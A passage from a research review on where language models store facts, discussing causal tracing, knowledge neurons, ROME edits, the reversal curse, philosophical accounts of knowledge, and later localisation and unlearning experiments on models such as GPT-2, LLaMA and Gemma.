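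Niu and colleagues also applied causal tracing to grammar in GPT-2 XL. For facts, they reproduced Meng and colleagues' average pattern, in which MLP layers matter most at an early site and attention matters most at a late one. MLP layers also had a weaker effect at the late site. This pattern disappeared for agreement between determiners and nouns. For agreement between subjects and verbs, MLP layers had their strongest effect around layers 30 to 35, while attention peaked earlier, at about layer 25. The division of labour that Meng and colleagues proposed therefore does not explain how the model chooses words in general, but it could still be right about facts.

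### Whether switching off neurons changes the answer

With the relevant neuron switched off, BERT still chose the right determiner in 94.8 per cent of the original pairs, down from 100 per cent. In three harder versions, with irregular nouns, an added adjective or both, accuracy fell by between 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points.

The probabilities changed much more than the answers. In results that Niu and colleagues plot, "this" rose by 316 per cent and "that" by 208 per cent, while "these" fell by 124 per cent and "those" by 158 per cent. They divide each change by the smaller of the two probabilities, so a fall of 158 per cent leaves about 39 per cent of the original probability. But the wrong answers started with much lower probabilities. As an invented example, if "those" fell from 0.100 to 0.039 while "that" rose from 0.001 to 0.003, the model's answer would still be "those".

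For facts, Niu and colleagues rely on *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which compared methods of model editing. It measured each method's *reliability*, which is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the edited prompt. On GPT-J, Dai and colleagues' method scored 1.66 per cent with the CounterFact dataset and 11.34 per cent with ZSRE, while ROME scored over 99 per cent with both. On another model, T5-XL, Dai and colleagues' method scored 47.86 per cent with CounterFact and 22.51 per cent with ZSRE.

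Niu and colleagues conclude that such low scores cannot support the knowledge neuron thesis. The scores mainly count against the claim that a few neurons hold all of a fact. If many units carry the information that a noun is plural and the search finds only the strongest, switching off that unit should make the right answer less probable without replacing it, and this is what happened. Niu and colleagues similarly describe the neurons as places where information is concentrated, while the rest of the model determines the answer. The results don't show whether this information is knowledge. Dai and colleagues designed their method for BERT, but the scores on facts come from other models.

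### Symmetry and synonyms

ROME almost always changes the answer to the edited prompt, so Niu and colleagues asked what else changes. They proposed two tests that a changed fact should pass.

The first is *bijective symmetry*. A relation is bijective if each subject has exactly one object and each object has exactly one subject, as is mostly true of countries and their capitals. For such a relation, changing (s, r, o) to (s, r, o*) should also produce (o*, r⁻¹, s), where r⁻¹ is the reverse relation. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make Rome the capital of Canada in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

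The second test is *synonymous invariance*, which requires an edit to still work when a synonym replaces a word in the prompt. Before editing, GPT-2 XL completed "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "dentist". After an edit, it completed the sentence with "lawyer". When "tooth pain" or "odontalgia" replaced "toothache", the edited model still produced "dentist".

Niu and colleagues also tested more facts. For symmetry, they used the relations "capital" and "capital of". For synonyms, they edited a person's field of work and asked about the person's occupation. An edit passes if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The table gives the scores they report, in per cent. The first figure in each pair is the score on the edited prompt, and the second is the score on the prompt that tests the consequence.

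| Example of an edit | Example of a test | Facts | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa is the capital of *Italy* | The capital of Italy is *Ottawa* | 234 | 96.37, 23.71 | 100, 33.40 |
| The capital of Canada is *Rome* | Rome is the capital of *Canada* | 703 | 99.79, 25.17 | 100, 33.64 |
| Anaxagoras works in the field of *linguistics* | Anaxagoras is a *linguist* | 568 | 99.82, 52.35 | 100, 58.36 |

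We can't tell how much of each score is due to the edit, because the table has no figures for the unedited models. A model that had learned little about Anaxagoras might have ranked "linguist" above "philosopher" even before the edit. The scoring is as lenient as Meng and colleagues', which makes the low scores for symmetry more striking.

However, the symmetry test requires more than symmetry, because "Canada" has to become more probable than "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of", and an edit about Canada leaves the model with everything it learned about Rome and Italy. If someone convinced you that the capital of Canada is called Rome, you might conclude that Canada has a town of that name and still believe that Italy's capital is Rome. Researchers also want an edit to leave facts about other subjects alone, so a test of side effects could count the same change to Rome as an error. *Fundamental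 Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists a related open problem, that some edits have many unknown consequences. Researchers could avoid much of the difficulty with the symmetry test by moving the capital to an invented town, or by measuring whether "Canada" becomes any more probable after "Rome is the capital of".

The synonym test does not have this problem. The model would answer "philosopher" rather than "linguist" only because of what it learned about Anaxagoras, which is what the edit was meant to change. If the edit had replaced a single fact underlying both phrasings, the answer for occupation should have changed along with the answer for field of work, but in about half the cases it did not.

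Niu and colleagues also used ROME to edit grammar, changing the verb after "The authors near the taxi drivers" from "are" to "is". The edited model also produced "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it kept the plural verb after "The pilots". Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that ROME alters particular associations between words. This is true, but ROME is designed to change the answer for one subject and leave similar subjects alone.

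Niu and colleagues conclude from these results that MLP weights store "token expression patterns". People can often describe these patterns in terms of grammar or meaning, but the patterns don't match linguistic or factual categories. On this view, the MLP weights contain no fact about Canada that an edit could change.

### A poor editor or missing knowledge

The same failures could occur if the model did store facts but ROME were bad at changing them. Before the edits, GPT-2 XL passed the symmetry and synonym tests for knowledge in these examples. It matched Ottawa with Canada whichever came first in the sentence, and it recommended a dentist for toothache, tooth pain and odontalgia.

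Niu and colleagues could reply that the model passed by using several separate patterns, each learned from different text, and that the edits revealed this. If a single stored fact had produced all the right answers, changing it should have changed them all. But this reply assumes that ROME changed whatever had produced the original answer. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that an edit may instead override the original from another layer. The fact about dentists could then still be intact in the model, producing "dentist" whenever the prompt didn't trigger the override.

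It helps to compare ROME with an editor that doesn't touch the weights at all. Yao and colleagues included one called IKE, which puts the new fact into the prompt along with some worked examples. They tested it for *portability*, their term for whether an edit carries over to related questions, and in particular whether it holds when:

- the question uses another name for the subject;
- the question runs in the reverse direction;
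- the answer requires one further step of reasoning.

For example, one edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The edited model should then place him in Ann Arbor during his studies, not in Dublin. Yao and colleagues used only questions for which the model could already supply the further fact, in this case the location of the University of Michigan. The table gives some of their results for GPT-J, in per cent.

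| Method | Other name for the subject | Reverse direction | One further step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 72.96 | 8.05 | 1.34 |
| ROME | 37.42 | 46.42 | 50.91 |
| MEMIT | 27.73 | 47.67 | 52.74 |
| New fact in the prompt | 88.77 | 92.96 | 55.38 |

GPT-J could therefore reverse a new fact about 93 per cent of the time when the fact was in its prompt, and half as often when ROME had written the fact into its weights. The model evidently can reverse facts, so its frequent failures after editing support the view that ROME is at fault. The result is also compatible with Niu and colleagues' view of MLP weights, since a fact in the prompt reaches the answer through attention and needs no change to the weights.

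Niu and colleagues also cite portability, the score on questions that need a further step of reasoning, as a sign that edits are fragile. It was about 50 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for rewordings. But GPT-J scored only 55 per cent when given the new fact in the prompt, so most of the shortfall seems to come from the model's weak reasoning. ROME's score of 51 per cent is also hard to reconcile with Niu and colleagues' statement that it can only edit the exact association between the words in the triple, because answers such as "Ann Arbor" were not in the edit. GPT-J was probably not just guessing these answers, since other methods scored as low as 1 per cent on the same questions.

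ROME still handles other names for the subject poorly. It computes its key from the tokens of the subject's name, so a different name may not trigger the edit. Fine-tuning did better with other names, but perhaps only because it changed too much. In Yao and colleagues' tests on CounterFact, fine-tuning GPT-J preserved only 1 per cent of the answers that should have stayed the same. Later work still tests portability. *EAMET* (2025), for example, uses a version with alternative names, reasoning and logically related changes.

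### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that facts learned through ordinary training, like those inserted with ROME, work in only one direction. They invented facts about fictional people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each. Some facts always gave the name first and others the description first. A third set gave both orders, to help the model learn that such sentences can be reversed.

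When the question followed the order of the training sentences, GPT-3 supplied the correct name 96.7 per cent of the time and the correct description 50.0 per cent of the time. In the reverse direction, it scored 0.1 and 0.0 per cent. It gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the data, so it wasn't merely failing to rank a partly learned answer first. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. But when Berglund and colleagues put such a fact in the prompt, models could reverse it, as Yao and colleagues found for GPT-J.

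Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with questions about real people. It could name a famous person's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the famous child only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment tentative, because they didn't know what text GPT-4 was trained on. Later training may also have taught it to avoid revealing personal information, although older models without such training showed the same gap.

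Berglund and colleagues suggest an explanation that resembles how ROME works. Training a model on "A is B" may change its representation of A, perhaps in the middle MLP layers, to include information about B. That step doesn't train the model to produce A when it later reads B. They cite ROME's one-way edits as further evidence of the reversal curse.

This helps Niu and colleagues because it shows that the failure is not limited to one editor, and that what training writes into the weights can also work in only one direction. But if one-way recall shows that something is not knowledge, then GPT-4 didn't know who Tom Cruise's mother is. The objection would then apply to the whole model, not just its MLP weights, and looking at attention as well would not find the missing knowledge.

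Berglund and colleagues point out that people also recall sequences less well backwards than forwards, but know of no human case as stark as GPT-3's. If someone failed to place the name Mary Lee Pfeiffer, we would normally say that the name didn't bring Tom Cruise to mind, not that the person had never known who his mother was.

The curse also depends on training. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained differently from Llama, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, and reported far better performance on reversal tasks. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, but the results show that one-way recall is not a fixed property of language models,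 so it can't by itself show that weights are unable to hold knowledge.

### What counts as knowledge

Niu and colleagues write that what ROME manipulates reflects "none of the traditional tautologies" that philosophers have associated with knowledge since Aristotle. They do not say which account of knowledge they have in mind, and the choice of account affects whether what ROME manipulates counts as knowledge.

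Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapt five philosophical accounts of knowledge to language models. The strictest about consequences is based on the philosopher Crispin Sartwell's view that knowledge is true belief, where a belief has to fit into a system of beliefs. In their version, a model M knows p if p is true and:

1. M believes p;
2. for every q that p implies, M believes q;
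3. M believes no q that implies that p is false.

Bijective symmetry is one case of the second condition. If Rome is the capital of Canada, then Canada is the country that has Rome as its capital, so a model that believed the first statement would have to believe the second. But no person fully meets this condition. To do so, someone who believes the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved yet.

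A more lenient account, which Fierro and colleagues take from J. L. Austin, requires only that a belief probably leads to other relevant, correct beliefs. They think this account matches tests of whether an edit also changes the model's answers about related facts, such as which league a footballer plays in after he changes clubs. By this standard, knowledge is partly a matter of degree, so a ROME edit that yields about half of the further conclusions has some of what knowledge requires.

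Fierro and colleagues also find that research on editing uses two standards for knowledge. Researchers say that a model knows a fact before an edit if it gives a single correct completion, but after the edit they also require it to give the new answer when the prompt is reworded. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, and the two groups preferred different definitions of knowledge.

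The synonym test faces an older philosophical problem. A person can know that dentists treat toothache without knowing that dentists treat odontalgia, because they have never met the word. Many philosophers since Gottlob Frege have held that swapping one name for another can turn a true statement about what someone knows into a false one. So a model's failure with "odontalgia" need not mean that it doesn't know what dentists treat. This argument is much less plausible for "tooth pain", or for the step from linguistics to "linguist".

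Strictly, the tests could show whether an edited model believes that Rome is the capital of Canada, but not whether it knows this, because nobody can know a falsehood. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* says that the usual comparison between model editing and belief revision is on "shaky theoretical ground", and treats it as an open question whether language models have editable beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* adds that, on many accounts, having a belief doesn't require an internal representation of it. If such an account is right, a model might believe that Ottawa is the capital of Canada even though no set of its weights encodes that belief.

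Something can also store a fact without knowing it. A printed phone book lists numbers by name, so finding the name for a given number could mean reading the whole book, but the book still contains that information. If "MLP weights store facts" means only that the model uses information in those weights to produce right answers, then one-way recall doesn't refute it. Niu and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against the idea that each fact is a single item that the model uses however the question is worded. This was the more ambitious part of the knowledge neuron thesis, and Meng and colleagues had already given up some of it when they said that GPT stores the two directions of a fact separately.

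### Whether understanding helps with control

Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing but reject their broader conclusion that a better understanding of a model's mechanisms may not always show how to change its behaviour. They think researchers' understanding has so far been too narrow. Meng and colleagues found that attention plays a part in recalling facts, yet ROME changes only an MLP layer. Niu and colleagues recommend studying the whole *circuit*, all the components that together produce an answer, and expect this to give researchers better control.

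Niu et al. did not test this prediction, since they didn't edit a circuit. They acknowledge that methods for finding circuits were still at an early stage and had worked on only a few tasks. The two positions also contradict each other less than the wording suggests, since Hase and colleagues could accept that a fuller account of recall would improve editing. A test would use a circuit to choose an edit, then check whether that edit carries over to synonyms and reversed questions better than one made without the circuit.

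## What later experiments show about where facts are stored

Hase and colleagues judged causal tracing by how well existing editing methods worked at each layer, and Niu and colleagues judged whether MLP weights store facts largely by what ROME failed to change. Better editing methods or better ways of finding facts might change either conclusion, and researchers have since worked on both. They have also planted information in chosen weights to test whether the usual methods can find it.

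### The best possible edit at a location

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch first presented at a workshop in 2024, starts from a case where location seemed to matter a great deal, though the case concerns truthfulness in general rather than any single fact. Kenneth Li, who also led the Othello-GPT experiment, had worked with colleagues to make a language model more truthful by changing 16 of its *attention heads*. Each layer has several of these heads, and each head moves its own mixture of information between tokens. Li and his colleagues trained a probe on every head to distinguish true answers from false ones, and picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then added to each chosen head's output a vector pointing from the average activation for false answers towards the average for true ones.

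Wang and Veitch repeated this on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They scored the answers for informativeness as well as truthfulness, since a model that always says "I don't know" never gives a false answer. The 16 chosen heads did far better than 16 random sets of 16 heads, which often made no noticeable difference to truthfulness. This comparison with other locations met one objection that Hase and colleagues had raised to such experiments.

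But the comparison was biased against the random heads, because the added vector comes from the same activations as the probe. Where the probe does badly, the activations for true and false answers are hard to tell apart, and the vector between their averages may be mostly noise. The random heads may have done worse only because their edits were worse.

To remove this handicap, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each location. If o is the list of outputs from all the heads in a layer, and W is the matrix through which they enter the residual stream, the layer normally adds Wo to the stream. The edited layer adds

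Wo + (a·o)Wb,

where the vector b settles what the edit adds and the number a·o settles how much of it to add for the current input. Training chose a and b to make true answers more probable relative to false ones, with b fixed at zero for every head outside the location under test.

To set an upper limit on how well an edit could work, Wang and Veitch trained a similar change with no restriction on the heads. Edits to the 16 chosen heads did about as well, but so did edits to many of the random sets. They then edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Five of these edits also matched the unrestricted change, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. If the 24 heads are typical, editing any one of roughly 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work as well as the unrestricted change.

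Wang and Veitch say that localisation "clearly fails" in this example, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Truthfulness might normally depend on 16 particular heads even though an edit elsewhere can override them, as Hase and colleagues suggested for facts. The experiment shows that you can't tell from an edit whether truthfulness depends on particular heads, even when the edit changes one head and works as well as any edit could. The edits are also less local than they sound, because only b is confined to the head under test, while a can respond to every head in the layer. A random head may therefore be writing out something that its neighbours detected.

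The heads with accurate probes kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the given answers instead of having it write one. Wang and Veitch think these heads might have some special connection with what the model "knows", but caution that the result is not rigorous evidence.

### Planting information in known weights

Localisation methods are normally impossible to mark right or wrong because nobody knows in advance where a trained model stores a fact such as the capital of Canada. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, solved this problem by choosing the location themselves. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older text. For each sentence,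 they randomly chose a small share of the value vectors in the MLP layers (the columns of W_out) and trained only those until the model could reproduce the sentence almost perfectly. They then tested whether localisation methods could identify the vectors they had trained.

Chang and colleagues tested five methods. One is integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues had used to find knowledge neurons. *Zero-out* switches off one unit at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts the sentence. *Activations* looks for units that contribute large vectors. *Slimming* and *Hard Concrete* come from research on shrinking networks. Both give every unit a multiplier, then train all the multipliers together to keep the sentence probable while switching off as many units as possible. Hard Concrete also pushes the multipliers towards 0 or 1.

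Planted sentences may not resemble what a model learns in ordinary training, so Chang and colleagues ran a second test on passages that the models had already memorised, including poems, famous quotations, web addresses and software licences. They switched off the units that a method picked for a passage and checked whether the model could still reproduce that passage and the others.

The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show the percentage of planted vectors that each method found when it could pick as many units as Chang and colleagues had trained. The last two show how many percentage points the model's accuracy fell when they switched off 0.5 per cent of the units in each layer above the first.

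| Method | Found, 0.1% of vectors planted | Found, 1% of vectors planted | Loss on the target passage | Loss on other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5 | 29.7 | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Slimming | 35.4 | 19.3 | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Zero-out | 14.3 | 4.1 | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8 | 4.3 | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Activations | 7.5 | 2.1 | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

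All five methods did better than chance, so they detect something about location. But integrated gradients missed 86 per cent of the planted vectors in the easier condition and 96 per cent in the harder one. A list of knowledge neurons could therefore be much better than a random list and still leave out most of the weights involved. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the planted vectors may have contributed nothing to the recitation, so the true performance may be somewhat better than these figures.

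The planting alone showed that a random thousandth of the value vectors, scattered over all the layers, was enough to hold a new sentence. This fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. It also means that successfully writing information into some weights is very weak evidence of where the model would have put it.

Chang and colleagues argue that switching units off is a better test of location than editing, because it gives the researcher much less freedom. Editing lets the researcher search for a vector that overrides the rest of the network, while switching a unit off just removes its contribution. This is a good reason to take the losses in the table seriously, although switching off a unit that only passes information along would also cause a loss.

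The units were not specific to one passage. When Chang and colleagues silenced the units for one postal address, GPT-2 XL also got much worse at reciting other addresses. They found similar interference among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. They leave open whether the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same units for related passages, in which case no method could separate them.

Chang and colleagues also compared spreading the silenced units over the network with concentrating them in one layer. Silencing 0.1 per cent of the units in each of 47 layers, about 300 in all, damaged the target passage more than silencing the same number in almost any single layer. The exception was the first layer, where silencing units also damaged other passages. They conclude that the memory of a passage is spread over many layers. The same need not be true of a single fact, since reciting a passage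 takes dozens of predictions and answering "Ottawa" may take only one. They also distinguish memorising a text from knowing something that one can express in different words.

Knowing exactly which weights hold a piece of information might not be enough to remove it while preserving everything else. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025), Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues studied cases where the researchers knew which weights held the information to be removed. Restricting the change to those weights did not always give a better balance between removing that information and preserving the rest.

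### Different neurons for different wordings

Dai and colleagues kept only the units that scored well for most wordings of a fact, which hides how much the units differ from one wording to another. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, ran the search separately for each wording and compared the results. For each fact, they computed

consistency = (neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for any wording).

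Suppose the search finds neurons A, B and C for one wording of a fact, A and D for a second, and E and F for a third. Only A appears more than once among the six neurons, so the consistency is 1/6, or about 0.17. If a fact had one fixed set of neurons and the search always found it, the consistency would be 1.

Chen and colleagues then classified facts as consistent or inconsistent, using either a fixed cut-off or an automatic one that separates the scores into two groups as cleanly as possible. They did this with Dai and colleagues' method and two others. The table gives the percentage of facts classified as inconsistent.

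| Model | Dai and colleagues' method, fixed cut-off | All three methods agree, fixed cut-off | Dai and colleagues' method, automatic cut-off | All three methods agree, automatic cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44 | 42 | 59 | 53 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 60 | 55 | 79 | 70 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84 | 77 | 77 | 70 |

With Dai and colleagues' method and the fixed cut-off, the idea that each fact has one set of neurons fits at most 56 per cent of the facts in GPT-2 and 16 per cent in Llama 3. Even these shares overstate the fit, because the consistent facts in Llama 3 had an average consistency of only 0.16, so about five in six of their neurons turned up for just one wording.

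The exact percentages don't mean much, because they depend on the choice of cutoff. Chen and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the two groups, but they formed the groups by splitting facts on the same score they then compared, so a large difference was inevitable. The agreement between all three methods is also weaker evidence than it appears, since the other two are refinements of integrated gradients and may share its mistakes. The low scores are more persuasive, because they would be hard to explain if the search were finding a fixed set of neurons for each fact with only occasional errors.

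Chen and colleagues also tried to erase each fact by setting the weights of its neurons to zero. In Llama 3, erasing the neurons for one wording of a consistent fact succeeded in 28 per cent of cases for that wording and 30 per cent for other wordings. For inconsistent facts, the figures were 34 and 4 per cent. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the second figure to 40 per cent, but it also worsened the model's answers to unrelated questions and more than doubled its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

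They propose to replace the idea of a fixed location with *query localisation*, in which the neurons associated with a fact depend on how the query for it is worded, and attention selects which neurons become active. For example, "The capital of China is" and "China's seat of government is" might activate different sets of neurons, each able to produce "Beijing".

To test the role of attention, they found the positions in the prompt that receive especially high attention and reduced the attention to them. This made the query's knowledge neurons less active and the right answer less probable, while the neurons for other wordings and random neurons changed little. The result partly answers Niu and colleagues' complaint that the knowledge neuron thesis neglects attention. But attention supplies part of the input to every later MLP layer, so we would expect removing the most attended information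 to make units that respond to it less active. The experiment shows that these neurons depend on attention, and "selection" is one way to describe that dependence.

Query localisation is also difficult to refute as a general account. Chen and colleagues treat facts with a fixed set of neurons as a special case of it, so both high and low consistency would fit. Their own editing method even suggests that some neurons do serve several wordings of an inconsistent fact. They gave each neuron the score

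β₁μ − β₂σ,

where μ is its average importance over all the wordings, σ is how much its importance varies between them, and β₁ and β₂ are constants. Neurons with high scores matter for every wording. Erasing just these neurons in Llama 3 worked on 30 per cent of other wordings, compared with 4 per cent for the neurons of a single wording, and raised perplexity by only 9 per cent. So the inconsistent facts seem to involve a mixture of shared and wording-specific neurons, and the search for a single wording mostly turns up the specific ones.

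### Redundant neurons

A fact could have no single location even when the wording stays the same. Chen and colleagues had earlier described *degenerate knowledge neurons*, which redundantly encode the same fact. They took the term "degenerate" from biology, where it describes different structures that can do the same job.

Redundancy creates a problem for any method that examines units one at a time. Suppose a model answers "Ottawa" whenever the support for that answer exceeds 1, and two neurons provide all the support, 1.5 each. Switching off either neuron leaves 1.5, so the answer changes only when both are off. A researcher who tests the neurons separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

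Dai and colleagues' score has the same weakness, because it varies one unit while all the others stay on. Redundancy may partly explain why Hard Concrete and Slimming, which switch off many units together, did much better than the other methods in Chang and colleagues' tests. Chang and colleagues noticed that Zero-out was not the best method even at erasing passages, and concluded that the effect of silencing single units doesn't reliably predict the effect of silencing many.

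### Looking a fact up and extracting it

If recalling a fact takes several steps, there may be no single place where the model stores it. In 2023, Mor Geva, who had earlier led the study of MLP layers as key-value memories, described three such steps with Jasmijn Bastings and two others in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. First, MLP layers add information about the subject at its last token, as in the mechanism Meng and colleagues had proposed. At "Canada", this might include its capital, languages and continent. Information about the relation, in this case "capital", then reaches the end of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in later layers extract the attribute that fits the relation and carry it to that same position, where the model answers.

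In this account, looking up a subject's attributes is a separate step from extracting the one that the question requires. This matters for editing because if you block the extraction of "Ottawa" for one kind of prompt, the vector at "Canada" may still contain the information, and a different kind of prompt may extract it.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), the main empirical reply to Hase and colleagues, builds on this. Guo and colleagues agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing. They think this is because it measures only a component's effect on the output, which favours components that extract an answer and format it. They call such methods *output tracing*, and expected better results from editing the MLP layers that perform the lookup.

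### Edits to the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues studied three language models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One of their two datasets lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. To find the lookup layers for these athletes, they trained probes to predict each athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they treated the MLP layers in those ranges as the lookup layers.

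This kind of probe would not work on CounterFact, their other dataset, because its answers don't fall into a few categories. For CounterFact, they first looked for components that directly affect the final scores of the right and wrong answers, and took these to be the extraction stage. Then they looked for the MLP layers whose outputs most affected those components. This is close to what Niu and colleagues recommended, since it uses part of a circuit to choose where to edit.

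They edited the models by fine-tuning only the selected components. They trained the models to give the new answers, still answer correctly about the remaining facts, and predict ordinary text well. In most comparisons, they also allowed the same number of weights to change for each localisation method. In one set of experiments, they tried only to make the models forget which athletes play basketball. The table shows how often the edited models still gave the original answer, first on the type of prompt used in training and then when they had to choose from a list of sports. The last column is the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. All figures are percentages.

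| Components changed | Original answer, trained prompt | Original answer, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Selected by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Selected by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Attribution patching is a faster way to approximate the kind of measurement used in causal tracing. Models edited using attribution patching appeared to have completely forgotten basketball when tested on the trained prompt, but still gave the right sport about three-quarters of the time when shown a list. Editing the lookup layers removed most of the remaining knowledge, but so did training all the MLP layers or the whole model. These results are strong evidence against output tracing, but much weaker evidence that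 localising helps at all.

Editing the lookup layers had a larger advantage when Guo and colleagues assigned 16 or 64 athletes a new sport, chosen at random from the other two. On multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new sport more often than models edited in any other way, by a margin of more than 40 per cent. Editing these layers also worked best on multiple-choice questions about CounterFact. In a third task, which replaced one whole sport with golf, the choice of location made little difference.

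Guo and colleagues also tested whether edits had removed the old information or only hidden it. They retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes and then asked about the other half. If an edit had removed the information, relearning the first half should not restore the second. After edits based on causal tracing, up to 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten sports came back, compared with about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. Edits to the whole model and to randomly chosen components resisted relearning nearly as well as edits to the lookup layers, so causal tracing was again the outlier. The same test on CounterFact was uninformative because almost nothing came back, whichever location was edited.

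Finally, Guo and colleagues used probes to look for the original sport inside the edited models. After edits based on output tracing, the probes still detected it almost perfectly in early layers. After edits to the lookup layers, the probes detected it much less often and detected the new sport in earlier layers. This is partly expected, because the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers and then trained those layers to give new answers. The multiple-choice results are better evidence, since they measure what the model does rather than what a classifier can read from it.

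### How far this answers Hase and colleagues

Guo and colleagues conclude that the relation between localisation and editing is "more nuanced" than Hase and colleagues suggested. Their results support this, but the two teams measured different things, as Hase and colleagues mostly measured how far an edit changed the answer to the edited prompt. By that measure, Guo and colleagues also found little difference between locations when they replaced one answer with another. They found differences when they asked the question in a new form, which suggests that studies of localisation should test edits on more than close rewordings.

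Guo and colleagues used the same band of layers for every athlete, so they also did not locate facts one by one. Their success therefore doesn't show that finding where a model stores one athlete's sport tells you where to edit that fact. They came closer to testing this with a version of the CounterFact task in which they edited 64 facts in four groups of 16, because different facts might be stored in different parts of the model. These edits held up slightly better on multiple-choice questions than editing all the facts together, but they also received twice as many training steps in total, which could explain the difference.

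Hase and colleagues advised ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early-to-middle layer. Gemma-7B has 28 layers, and its lookup layers for athletes are layers 2 to 7, so someone following that advice would have edited in or near the same region without locating anything. Guo and colleagues compared the lookup layers with randomly chosen MLP layers and with all MLP layers, but comparing them with a fixed band of early layers would have better tested whether studying the mechanism helped.

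The lookup layers are also a very large location, with about 1.13 billion weights for one set of 16 CounterFact facts. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues learned which individual weights to set to zero, and compared methods that removed similar numbers of weights. Removing about six million was enough for an edit. Editing the lookup layers still gave better results on multiple-choice questions, but there were no significant differences on CounterFact's rewordings or on its questions about similar subjects. Six million weights is still a much larger location than the two to five neurons that Dai and colleagues assigned to a fact.

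### Results on newer models

The largest model in Hase and colleagues' experiments was GPT-J, from 2021. Guo and colleagues extend part of the finding to three models from 2024, in which edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than training the whole model, and sometimes did worse. But they did not edit each fact at different layers in turn and measure how edit success related to the tracing effect. We therefore can't tell from their results whether tracing would explain as little of the variation in edit success in Gemma or Llama 3 as it did in GPT-J.

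Niu and colleagues' newest model was LLaMA-2. Chen and colleagues tested both LLaMA-2 and Llama 3, and found in each that the neurons for one wording of a fact often differ from those for another. This resembles the failures with synonyms after ROME edits, but the experiment is different and doesn't include grammatical tasks or reversed questions, which Niu and colleagues relied on for much of their argument. With the fixed cut-off, inconsistent facts were more common in Llama 3 than in LLaMA-2, while with the automatic one the three methods agreed on 70 per cent in both, so there is no clear sign that facts have more stable locations in newer models. All the models in these experiments have fewer than ten billion parameters, and much larger ones might distribute their facts differently.
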